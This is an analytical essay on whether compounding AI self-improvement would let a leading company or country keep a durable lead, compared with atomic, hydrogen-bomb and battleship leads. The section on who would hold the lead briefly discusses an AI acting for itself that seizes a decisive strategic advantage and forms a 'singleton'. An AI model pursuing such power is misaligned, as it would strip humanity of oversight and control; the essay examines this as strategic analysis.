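# Whether compounding self-improvement would make an AI lead unlike past technological leads

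## What is the argument that an AI lead would be different?

A technological lead is a period in which one company or country can do something its rivals cannot yet. Such leads have often been short. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949. Owning the bomb did not speed up the design of the next one, because that work depended on physicists, whom the Soviet Union also had.

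An AI lead might be different because designing AI models is intellectual work, which AI models can do. A developer with the best model could use it to build a better one sooner, then use that one to build the next, and so pull further ahead of its competitors. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, and it might turn an ordinary lead into a lasting one.

The frontier means the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. The public frontier consists of the best models that outsiders can use, which can be less capable because developers may keep their strongest models in-house. A follower is a developer or country whose best model is weaker than the leader's.

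The distance between the leader and the follower can be measured in time or in capability. A clock-time lead is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The lag, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, is easier to observe, but the two can differ if the pace of progress changes. A capability lead is how much better the leader's systems are at one moment, expressed as a ratio or a difference in score. One common yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, or standard tests. A six-month lead may mean a barely noticeable difference in capability when progress is slow and a huge one when it is fast.

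### What goes into a frontier model

The most important inputs to AI development are chips, algorithms, data and researchers. Chips provide compute, the computing power developers use to train models, run experiments and run the finished models. Developers train a model by using huge amounts of text to tune its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers in its network. In a further stage called reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

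Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that results improve smoothly with more compute. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. A better algorithm shifts the whole curve, so that $5 million buys what used to cost $10 million. Companies find many small algorithmic improvements, some that double efficiency, and occasionally one that increases it tenfold. Amodei guessed that together these came to about a fourfold gain per year, and wrote that companies spend the savings on training smarter models.

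Better algorithms also come partly from compute. Developers need chips to train the models they release, and they use extra chips to try out ideas and to train models they never release. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said the model that prompted Amodei's essay cost about $6 million to train, but reports that Amodei could not confirm said the company had 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion.

Labor is the most obvious of these inputs that AI could supply. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides the human work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). Claude already writes most of the company's code and can carry out a well-specified experiment, but people are still better at judging which problems matter and which results to trust. If AI took over that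 part, it would also supply algorithms, which are what researchers produce. It can already generate some training data. Chips are harder for AI to supply, because a model may help design a chip but someone still has to build the factory.

That difference is why much of the debate is about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates through better algorithms and data alone. Such a process would run on a fixed stock of chips, so it would not have to wait for construction.

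### From Good to Bostrom

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described the basic idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

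Good's argument does not show that the improvements would continue. It also leaves out rivals, so it does not cover who would benefit.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), addresses whether improvement would continue by comparing self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if each neutron produces more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it produces fewer. In the Chicago reactor the average reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Most new neutrons appear at once, and are called prompt neutrons, but a few appear late, and the reaction needed the late ones to keep growing. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached an average of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The pace of growth therefore depends on the length of each cycle as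 well as the return per cycle, and an AI that can improve its own software has a much shorter cycle than one that must wait for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to bring high returns. He argued that agriculture, science and computers all brought gains, but humans could never use those gains to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could make the equivalent improvements to itself. He also set out the opposite case, in which the easy discoveries run out, each further gain takes exponentially more effort, and self-improvement stalls. He left open which case is right. Researchers now often frame the question in terms of the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In a simple model where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency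 arrives sooner than the one before if r is above 1, and later if r is below 1.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Katja Grace explains the reasoning in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a chapter summary for a reading group. Leading technological projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If AI progress accelerates steeply as it nears superintelligence, a project that began just behind the leader may still be far less capable when the leader gets there. Bostrom is describing a large lead in capability. The follower might be only weeks behind, and whether that is long enough for the leader to dominate depends on what it can do in those weeks.

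Grace's post also includes a good reply by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. New technologies normally spread, because a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and it usually earns more by selling the tool than by keeping it to itself. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Anyone who expects AI to give a decisive advantage therefore has to show why AI is unusual.

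That test still seems the right one, but its number is out of date. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November 2026 stock market listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). By Christiano's arithmetic, a developer with that much to spend would need a roughly 120-fold jump, which is still enormous but smaller than the original figure.

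Kokotajlo (2019) took Bostrom's side in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, arguing by analogy with historical cases that gradual progress, and not only a sudden jump, could lead to such an advantage.

### The argument as policy

By the mid-2020s, the idea had moved from philosophy into arguments about China. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in his series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, and argued that every month of lead would matter.

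Amodei's January 2025 essay defended American export controls on AI chips. He expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive, most likely, in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, both countries would have such systems; otherwise, the United States and its allies would have them alone, at least for a while. Amodei added that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can eventually help to make smarter AI. He called this "at least the possibility" and said it was unclear whether the United States and its allies would remain the only ones with such systems. He offered no model of how a temporary lead would become durable.

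Sixteen months later, his company, Anthropic, described a mechanism in *2028* (2026), a policy paper dated May 14. A lab with more chips can run more experiments and so find more algorithmic improvements, and this process speeds up as AI models do more of the research. Anthropic argued that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and that better algorithms then give the leader a durable lead in AI as a whole. It estimated the American lead at the time as "at least several months" and thought it might be possible to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

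The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the one Anthropic hopes for, the United States has tightened its chip controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the gap is growing. The lead attracts allies, customers and scientific talent, which strengthens the United States further. In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind.

In this darker scenario, China's chip production is still weak and American labs still have AI to help with their research. The followers keep up anyway because they smuggle and buy American chips and use them in overseas data centers. They also use American models for their own research and train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones, which is called distillation. So even in Anthropic's account, compounding protects a lead only if governments also keep followers away from the leader's chips and models.

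Anthropic also claims much less than Bostrom. It expects a continuing contest and rejects the idea of a race with a finish line, so its "durable lead" is not a decisive strategic advantage.

The company has an obvious interest in making this argument. It asks for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and government promotion of American AI abroad, each of which would hinder its competitors or enlarge its market. Investors valued it at $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*), and a lead that compounds is worth more to shareholders than one that fades. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai found that the proposals in another of Amodei's policy essays closely matched the company's commercial interests. The newsletter ChinAI accused the company of being unwilling to consider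 contrary evidence (*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, 2026).

The claim that an AI lead will compound could still be true. Good and Bostrom made earlier versions of it, and neither was selling an AI model. But Anthropic's assertion of it should count for little until someone checks the steps in the argument.

### Six premises

The argument comes apart into six claims, and each could fail while the others hold.

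1. AI speeds up AI research. The whole process has to go faster, and faster coding alone may not achieve that. Anthropic itself cites Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall pace, and reports that human review of code has become a new bottleneck. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that the recent gains will carry over to research as a whole. They came largely from training on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as code and mathematics, and choosing a research direction is not such a task.

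2. The speed-up goes mainly to the leader. Followers who can rent a model close to the leader's best will speed up too. So will followers with a good open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run.

3. Returns do not fall too fast. If each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, the leader spends its extra research effort on standing nearly still, while followers work through easier problems that the leader has already solved.

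4. Compute does not bind. AI researchers have to test their ideas on chips, as human researchers do. A lab with a million tireless AI researchers and a fixed number of chips may mostly have a longer queue.

5. Followers cannot copy quickly enough. Diffusion, the spread of knowledge or technology from the leader to others, can happen through distillation, publications, departing employees or theft. One objection to Amodei, in the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, was that China and several others could steal the first such models almost immediately. The same post raises the answer that they would probably lack the compute to compete with them.

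6. The lead lasts long enough to matter. The leader has to turn better models into something that followers cannot undo when they arrive, such as military or industrial strength. This takes time in the physical world, even if the research does not.

Someone who finds each of the six premises fairly likely may still find the conclusion unlikely. Multiplying six separate probability estimates would be too simple, though, because the premises are not independent. For example, if rivals are slow to copy the leader, the speed-up is more likely to stay with the leader and the lead is more likely to last.

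The compute premise is awkward because it is in tension with Anthropic's case for export controls, which depends on chips mattering a great deal. A software intelligence explosion requires progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, so chips can't matter too much. Both positions can hold if AI labor and compute each make the other more productive, though some tension remains. If scarce chips limit research so much that extra AI researchers add little, the side with more chips still leads, but it has an ordinary lead in resources that a follower can close by obtaining the chips.

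### Who would hold the lead

The answer may also depend on whether the leader is a company, a country or an AI system acting for itself.

A company would probably find it hardest to keep a lead. Export controls do not shield it from domestic rivals, and Amodei expected several American companies to have the millions of chips required. Employees can also move between those companies more easily than to a hostile country. The United States could hold a durable lead even if no single company did, because only foreigners would have to stay behind. In Anthropic's favorable scenario, a small number of labs share the frontier, and all of them are American.

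In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom thought that a single corporation or small group was more likely to make a critical algorithmic breakthrough than to gain a similarly large advantage by controlling most of the world's computing power. A lead in algorithms might therefore belong to a company, while a lead in computing power would tend to go to those who already have wealth or state power. A company could also lose its lead to a government that sees an intelligence explosion coming and decides to take control of the project.

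Bostrom thought that a superintelligence acting for itself, if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, would be more likely than a group of people to use it to form a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the top of the world order. But capability alone would not give an AI that advantage, because its copies would also have to act as one. Grace points out that the copies could together outproduce humanity and still hold no strategic advantage if different owners controlled them for different ends.

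If a rival steals a company's model, the company loses much of its lead, but a system with aims of its own might lose nothing, because it would then be running in two places. Bostrom warned that AIs built from the same template might all contain the same flaw in their controls.

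## Why did earlier technological leads fade?

Three military leads in the twentieth century ended because rivals matched the new technology within a few years. An AI lead would last only if rivals did not catch up in the same way.

### Three leads and how they ended

The American atomic monopoly lasted 49 months, from July 1945 to August 1949. Spying is the best-known reason it ended. Soviet agents delivered perhaps 10,000 typewritten pages on the American and British work, and the first Soviet bomb was a copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. But Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, cites a common estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union only one to two years. If so, the monopoly would have lasted five or six years without spying.

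Ord thinks that one of the most important secrets was that an atomic bomb was feasible. Until a government knew that, it had to risk enormous sums on a project that might produce nothing. In 1943 the Soviet project had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, while the American one employed about 125,000 people at its peak a year later. Hiroshima showed that a bomb was feasible, and Soviet leaders immediately expanded their program.

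The underlying physics was also hard to keep secret. After the discovery of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, became public in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer independently saw the possibility of a chain reaction, all within about a week. Even the secrecy gave Soviet scientists a clue, because in 1940 they noticed that the names of prominent American physicists had vanished from the journals. Experts also moved between countries. At first this mostly helped the leader, because Hitler had driven many Jewish scientists out of Europe. But Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who joined the British program, passed detailed bomb designs to Moscow.

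The American lead in hydrogen bombs, which get part of their energy from fusing light atoms, was either nine months or three years, depending on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The United States exploded an 80-ton experimental device in November 1952. Nine months later, the Soviet Union tested a much less powerful bomb that, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Response*, was small enough to drop from an airplane. But its design could not reach the largest yields, and the Soviet Union did not test a bomb of the modern two-stage type until November 1955.

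Spying seems to have mattered less for the hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, used declassified Soviet documents to argue that each country largely reinvented the weapon. Fuchs had lost contact with the American work in 1946, five years before the Americans hit on the two-stage design. Hirsch and Mathews, in a 1990 article republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), argued that fallout from the 1952 test may have revealed the key idea of compressing the fusion fuel very strongly. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* also found the Soviet breakthrough puzzling. Wellerstein and Geist have the stronger case, because even after building their own bomb, Soviet scientists remained unsure whether American bombs worked on the same principle.

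The third lead was Britain's in battleships. The Royal Navy launched HMS Dreadnought in February 1906 and commissioned it that December. It was faster than other battleships and carried ten heavy guns when they had four. But an Italian engineer had publicized the idea in 1903, and the American, Italian and Japanese navies were already planning such ships, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Germany commissioned its first in October 1909. By 1910 even Brazil had stronger ships than the original, according to The National Interest's *This One Battleship Changed Naval Warfare Forever*.

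Dreadnought also made Britain's large fleet of older battleships obsolete, so Germany had a smaller gap to close. Britain lost its technical lead but could still build more ships, and when war came in 1914 it had 29 of the new battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17.

Leads can also fade because further improvements stop being worth much, as happened with nuclear weapons. Designers could make two-stage bombs almost arbitrarily powerful, but a country that can already destroy its enemy's cities gains little from a bigger explosion. That may be why, as Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute observes, it is not clear that coming second, or even fourth, made much difference during the Cold War.

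### How long did leads usually last?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared six races between the United States and the Soviet Union. For each race, he roughly estimated the time between the first country's success and the second's.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | US, 1945 | USSR, 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | US, 1952 | USSR, 1953 or 1955 | 36 months |
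| Satellite launch | USSR, 1957 | US, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | USSR, 1961 | US, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | US, 1959 | USSR, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | 60 months |

The median gap is 20 months, but it depends heavily on which Soviet hydrogen bomb test is counted. Bostrom's 36-month gap for that weapon runs to the 1955 test. Counting the 1953 test instead would cut the median to between six and seven months. The sample also consists of technologies that both superpowers badly wanted, so it offers little evidence of how long a lead lasts when the rival isn't trying to catch up.

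Countries further behind took longer to catch up, though their order sometimes changed. France tested an atomic bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, but China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, a year before France did. Going from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb took the United States seven years and China three.

Bostrom suggested that mathematical inventions may be a closer match for AI, because they need no new factories. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers discovered two central ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first sharing a key, and kept them to themselves. Academics discovered the same ideas without a leak, or even knowing that someone else had succeeded, and published them in 1976 and 1978.

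China held a monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years by keeping its production secret, but Bostrom's examples suggest that technology now spreads far faster.

### What would self-improvement change?

Self-improvement would affect some of these causes of erosion and not others.

| What eroded the lead | Example | Effect of AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Limited gains from further improvement | Ever larger nuclear bombs | Weakens it: a better model also speeds up work on the next one |
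| Moving experts | Refugee physicists | Weakens it, if AI replaces the people rivals could hire |
| Proof that the technology works | Hiroshima | Leaves it alone |
| Independent invention | Chain reaction, public-key cryptography | Leaves it alone, though the leader may have moved on by then |
| Spying | Soviet copy of the Nagasaki bomb | Might strengthen it: a stolen model can itself do research |
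| Rivals' greater effort | Soviet program after Hiroshima | Might strengthen it: fear of a permanent lead is a reason to spend more |

The two causes that self-improvement would weaken did little to end the atomic monopoly. By late 1945, Soviet scientists had proof that the bomb worked, stolen designs and their government's full support. They would have had all three even if the American bomb had been able to improve its own design. Self-improvement would matter if it put the leader much further ahead by the time the follower reached the leader's old position.

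Spying threatens an AI lead more than the atomic case alone suggests. After stealing a bomb design, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium, whereas a thief with enough chips can use a stolen AI model at once. Ord guesses that even an AI group with security as tight as that of Los Alamos, the main American bomb laboratory, would lose its key ideas within about two months to two years. If the leader were improving very quickly, a two-year-old secret might be worth little to a rival, but a two-month-old one could still be worth a great deal.

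### Did earlier technologies really not compound?

AI looks more exceptional beside bombs and battleships, which help little in making the next one, than beside technologies that help produce their successors. Machinists use lathes and milling machines to make more precise lathes and milling machines. Engineers design new chips on computers that run on older chips. Industrial growth also led to more growth, as factories made steel and machinery for more factories and the profits paid for expansion. Grace adds the example of writing, which might have looked to its inventor like a way to speed up self-improvement radically. She doubts that a lone inventor should have hoarded it in the hope of seizing power.

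Past technologies also compounded, but the benefits did not stay with whoever started first. A machine-tool company, for example, makes its money by selling tools to other factories, which can use them to improve their own production. Each round of improvement therefore strengthens the whole industry, including the leader's competitors.

Governments sometimes tried to stop their technology from spreading. Kokotajlo, writing from memory, says that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but that spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He thinks an AI project could do better, because secrets leak much more easily from a whole economy than from a single organization. That is plausible for a small, secretive project, but less so for a company with thousands of employees and a product on sale around the world.

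Grace also asked why anyone should expect intelligence to explode abruptly when money, which people can also invest to get more of, normally grows at a steady exponential rate. One reader answered that modern growth looks steady only to people living through it, and would look explosive to someone from a premodern society. That is a good answer, but it doesn't help the case for a lasting lead, because several countries went through the industrial explosion at roughly the same time.

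### Thirty years ahead

Industrialization did make a technological lead a bigger military advantage. When weapons improved slowly, an army 30 years ahead of its enemies had only a modest advantage. Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 essay that this changed once industrial progress became fast. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete a decade or so later. Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. He roughly estimated that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance against everyone else in 1910.

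No country ever got 30 years ahead, because the great powers kept pace with one another. But if AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, 30 years' worth of progress would take between about four months and three years, and leads of that length are not unusual.

Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research because they would still depend on people and human institutions. A project could also use everyone else's published discoveries while hiding its own, so it would not have to out-invent the rest of the world. He put the chance that some project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world at 30% or more, though he later acknowledged a big mistake in the argument. Aschenbrenner similarly wrote in Situational Awareness that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led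 coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War.

One reader of Kokotajlo's essay objected that a country sent back in time would leave behind the trade and supplies it relied on. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe before the German economy collapsed, and then used the conquered industry. The reader answered that Germany in 1939 had too little fuel and ammunition in reserve even for the conquest, and that its tanks would have run out of gas because the industry of 1910 could not have provided enough fuel, or steel, of the right quality. Kokotajlo conceded that the reader might be right. The same reader offered the American invasion of Afghanistan as a real case of a roughly 30-year gap. Most of the serious weapons there dated from the Soviet war of the 1980s, and the United States still suffered a political defeat.

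The objection shows that a lead in one technology is worth less than a lead in everything, which is what Kokotajlo's time travelers would have. It does not refute the idea that faster progress makes a given lead more valuable. Another reader argued that an aircraft manufacturer sent back 30 years could build little, because it would lack the materials and parts that other companies supply. Similarly, an AI company might be years ahead in algorithms but depend on chips from suppliers that also serve its rivals.

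### A difference in kind or in degree?

AI differs from machine tools in one way that favors the leader. Someone who buys a lathe can take it apart and use it to make another, but an AI company's customer usually gets only the model's answers, while the weights stay on the company's computers. A third reader of Kokotajlo's essay compared this with Google, which profits from its search algorithms without handing them over. So an AI company can sell its product and still keep much of the improvement loop to itself, unless customers learn enough from the answers to build something similar.

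The other difference is how much of the work of improving itself a technology can do. A lathe cannot design the next lathe, and chip-design software cannot build a chip factory. AI can already do more of the work of improving AI, but the work left to humans limits how much this speeds up progress. Suppose AI could instantly do the tasks that take up half the time needed to build a better model, while the rest took as long as before. By Amdahl's law, the whole process would be only twice as fast. If those tasks took up 90% of the time, it would be 10 times as fast, and at 99% it would be 100 times as fast, so going from 90% to 99% would speed it up by the same factor as the first 90% did.

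A difference in degree could therefore have effects that look like a difference in kind, but only near the end of the process. Bostrom used "crossover" for the point at which an AI system contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world combined. Until then, AI is more like machine tools and chip-design software than the contrast with bombs and battleships suggests.

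## Does compounding widen a lead in time or only in capability?

Compounding on its own does not lengthen a lead in time. If two developers go through the same process of self-improvement and one starts six months after the other, it also finishes six months later. But compounding can enormously widen the gap in capability between their models during those six months.

### Two developers on one curve

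Suppose a leader and a follower independently improve their models in exactly the same way, except that the follower is six months behind. The follower's models are always as good as the leader's were six months ago, and they will take another six months to match the leader's current models, whatever the growth curve looks like.

The capability lead depends on the growth curve. Suppose the leader's capability starts at 1 and doubles every six months, and the follower is six months behind on the same curve. When the leader reaches 2, the follower is at 1, and when the leader reaches 4, the follower is at 2, so the ratio stays at 2.

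Now suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before: six months, then three, then one and a half. The leader reaches 4 at month 9. The follower is then where the leader was at month 3, halfway through the first doubling, at about 1.4. The leader's models are about 2.8 times as capable as the follower's. When the leader completes its third doubling, at month 10.5, the ratio is about 4.8. If progress gets harder and each doubling takes twice as long as the last, the ratio shrinks.

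| Growth curve | Leader's doublings (month) | Capability ratio at each | Clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6, 12, 18 | 2, 2, 2 | 6 months |
| Each doubling takes half as long | 6, 9, 10.5 | 2, 2.8, 4.8 | 6 months |
| Each doubling takes twice as long | 6, 18, 42 | 2, 1.4, 1.2 | 6 months |

These figures assume a constant growth rate within each doubling. If growth accelerated smoothly, the middle row would read 2, 3 and 5.

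For the general formula, write A(t) for the leader's capability at time t and L for the lead in months. The follower's capability is A(t − L), so:

capability ratio = A(t) / A(t − L) = 2^n

Here n is the number of doublings, including fractions, that the leader has made in the last L months. A six-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as the follower if capability doubles every six months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

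The accelerating case goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the ever-faster computers they designed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on self-improvement, retells the model. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the third six months, so speed becomes infinite after four years. In the example above, the leader's capability becomes infinite at month 12, when the follower has just reached 2 and is still six months behind.

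Halving the time for each successive doubling is an extreme assumption, even for an intelligence explosion. In the simple model where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, where r is the returns to research. This factor is always above one half. With r at 2, it is about 0.71, and the ratios would be 2, about 2.5 and about 3.3. The slowing case in the table corresponds to an r of 0.5.

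*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that the "generation time", or how long one trip around the improvement loop takes, probably cannot shrink to zero. On the path the paper finds plausible, growth speeds up from a human-paced exponential to a much faster one, then later levels off near some ceiling. Suppose the doubling time fell from six months to one month. With a six-month lead, the leading AI would be twice as capable as its follower at first, 64 times as capable during the fast phase, and about equally capable at the ceiling.

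### Gaps that grow and shrink at once

Whether a capability lead is growing can also depend on the scale. Elo ratings in chess, for example, are logarithms of a measure of playing strength. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. In the steady case above, the ratio between the two developers' scores is constant, but the difference doubles every six months. Measuring the lead in time avoids this problem, because any two scales that rank models in the same order give the same date for when the follower caught up.

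*The Perception of Technological Gap and Technological Lag*, an essay from about 1990, gives an example in which a country's lag in years shrinks while the difference in capability grows. A technology in country A doubles in capability every five years. Country B was 20 years behind A in 1970 but only ten years behind in 1990. If A's capability was 1 in 1950, the difference between the countries grew from 15 to 192 between 1970 and 1990, while the ratio fell from 16 to 4. Someone could truthfully report either that B was catching up or that it was falling further behind, depending on the measure.

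Economists use the same model for countries. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that two economies on the same exponential curve keep their relative sizes, but if the curve's growth rate keeps rising, the larger economy's share keeps growing. The blog ChatGDP compares the effect to the Tour de France, where riders a fixed time apart spread out on a downhill stretch even if they all pedal equally hard. In the blog's central scenario, poorer countries adopt AI ten years after rich ones. By the end of a 25-year period, that delay alone leaves their average income at about a fifth of what it would otherwise have been.

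Rasmus Andersen, commenting on a draft of that post, objected that followers often do not trace the leader's curve at all. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, and much of the world has still not fully adopted electricity. The post's author accepted that a constant delay was probably too optimistic. The objection applies to AI developers too. If a follower lacks the chips or staff to repeat what the leader did, it will improve more slowly than the leader did, and its lag in time will grow. That shortage would make the follower fall behind even if progress did not compound.

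### Kokotajlo's correction

Kokotajlo later acknowledged confusing these two kinds of lead. His 2019 essay relied on the claim that a developer could keep a lead of 0.3 to 3 years for several years while progress sped up. In a 2021 review of the essay, he withdrew his argument for that claim and recommended leaving the essay out of a retrospective on 2019's posts.

The review uses a toy model in which several projects discover ideas. A project can publish an idea, which makes it available to everyone, or hoard it, so that others must rediscover it. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it finds new ones. Its lead can be measured in ideas or in years. A project with 100 hoarded ideas is 90 ideas ahead of a project with 10, but that does not show how long the second project would take to catch up.

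If every project shares nothing, the leader gets further ahead in ideas because it has more to build on, but its lead in years stays the same. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but they are still three seconds apart when both are on the highway.

In a more realistic version, the leader discovers 10% of its new ideas itself and gets 90% from public research. Kokotajlo likened this to a strong wind that provides 90% of the front car's acceleration and pushes both cars equally. The lead then grows slightly when measured in ideas but shrinks dramatically when measured in time.

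Suppose the leader has kept 30 ideas secret and the follower gains 10 ideas a year, mostly from published work. The leader is then three years ahead. If faster public research raises the follower's rate to 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. Even if the leader has meanwhile doubled its secret ideas to 60, it is only about seven months ahead.

The effect of a speed-up on a lead in time depends on when it reaches each developer. If an AI developer gets faster by using its own models, a follower has to build equally good models before it gets the same help, so a follower six months behind speeds up six months later. A model that anyone can rent can speed up both developers at about the same time. If a tenfold speed-up reaches both on the same day, a follower that needed six months to catch up now needs about 18 days.

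Faster progress does not make an ordinary lead decisive if everyone speeds up equally. A tenfold speed-up may cut the lead needed for dominance from 30 years to three, but it also cuts an existing three-year lead to less than four months. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a period would be almost as hard as growing a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

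He did list some forces that could lengthen a lead. A leading project attracts talent and investment more easily, can lobby for regulations that hold back its competitors, and may get more data because it has more users. He thought these forces would have to be very strong to offset the automatic shrinkage.

Kokotajlo still thought that one company could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He did not explain the 30% figure, but simple arithmetic makes it look less arbitrary. If rivals get only the other 70% of new ideas, the leader gains about five months on them each year. With a 10% share, it gains little more than one month a year. Both gains are upper limits, because rivals would also have some secrets and because accelerating public research would keep shrinking whatever lead the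 company had built up.

### A speed-up only the leader has

A clock-time lead grows when the follower takes longer than the leader did to make the same progress. Suppose a leader that is six months ahead works twice as fast for a year, while the follower carries on as before. The leader makes two years' worth of progress and the follower makes one, so the leader is now 18 months ahead at the follower's pace. In general, a leader that starts L months ahead and works m times as fast as the follower for t months ends up L + (m − 1)t months ahead at the follower's pace.

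The lag grows by less. After that year, the follower has reached a level that the leader passed nine months ago, so the lead measured by looking back is nine months. At its present speed, however, the follower would need 18 months to reach the leader's current position.

The length of the lead in time depends on the follower's future speed. If the follower also starts working twice as fast at the end of the year, it can cover the 18 months of progress in nine. Both developers then move at the same speed, and the lead stays at nine months. A year of sole access to the speed-up has therefore permanently lengthened the lead by three months rather than twelve.

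If the follower gets the same speed-up s months after the leader, the lead settles at:

L/m + s(1 − 1/m)

This is a weighted average of the original lead and the delay. The table shows the result for a leader that starts six months ahead.

| Follower gets the speed-up | Final lead, twofold speed-up | Final lead, tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| On the same day | 3 months | 0.6 months |
| 3 months later | 4.5 months | 3.3 months |
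| 6 months later | 6 months | 6 months |
| 12 months later | 9 months | 11.4 months |

In the six-month row, both developers follow the same curve, and the follower speeds up at the same capability level as the leader did. The lead shrinks if the follower speeds up before reaching that level, perhaps by renting the leader's model, and grows if something delays the speed-up beyond it.

With a large speed-up, the original lead hardly matters. A developer that was two years behind but got a tenfold speed-up one month after the leader would end up about three months behind. This assumes it could use the speed-up equally well, which a developer with far fewer chips could not.

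A leader that is only further along the same curve can easily seem to have a speed-up of its own. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, published a scenario called AI 2027. It measures AI's help with research by a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means a developer makes as much progress on algorithms in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it, including time for experiments. In the scenario's August 2027, the leading Chinese developer is two months behind its American rival and has a multiplier of 10, compared with the rival's 25.

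If those multipliers stayed fixed, the American company would gain another month and a half on its rival every month. But in the scenario, the American company had a multiplier of 10 in June, so the Chinese developer is where a two-month lag on the same curve would put it. If it stayed on that curve, it would reach 25 in October, still two months behind. The AI Futures Project does expect the gap to lengthen, because of new restrictions on chip exports that would slow only the Chinese developer.

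Anthropic's hope that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months is also about time. Compounding supports it only if American developers get a speed-up that their Chinese rivals get much later or not at all. Anthropic's mechanism includes such a speed-up because it starts with American developers having more chips.

### Which lead gives power?

A reader of Kokotajlo's 2021 review asked whether the ability to dominate rivals would depend on the lead in ideas rather than years. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and called his own model "a bit janky". He had measured leads in years and assumed that the lead needed for dominance shrinks as progress speeds up. He thought a better model would use the lead in ideas directly. He suggested that historical data could support such a model if the lead in years needed for dominance had shrunk in step with the growing number of ideas per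 year, but he had no such data.

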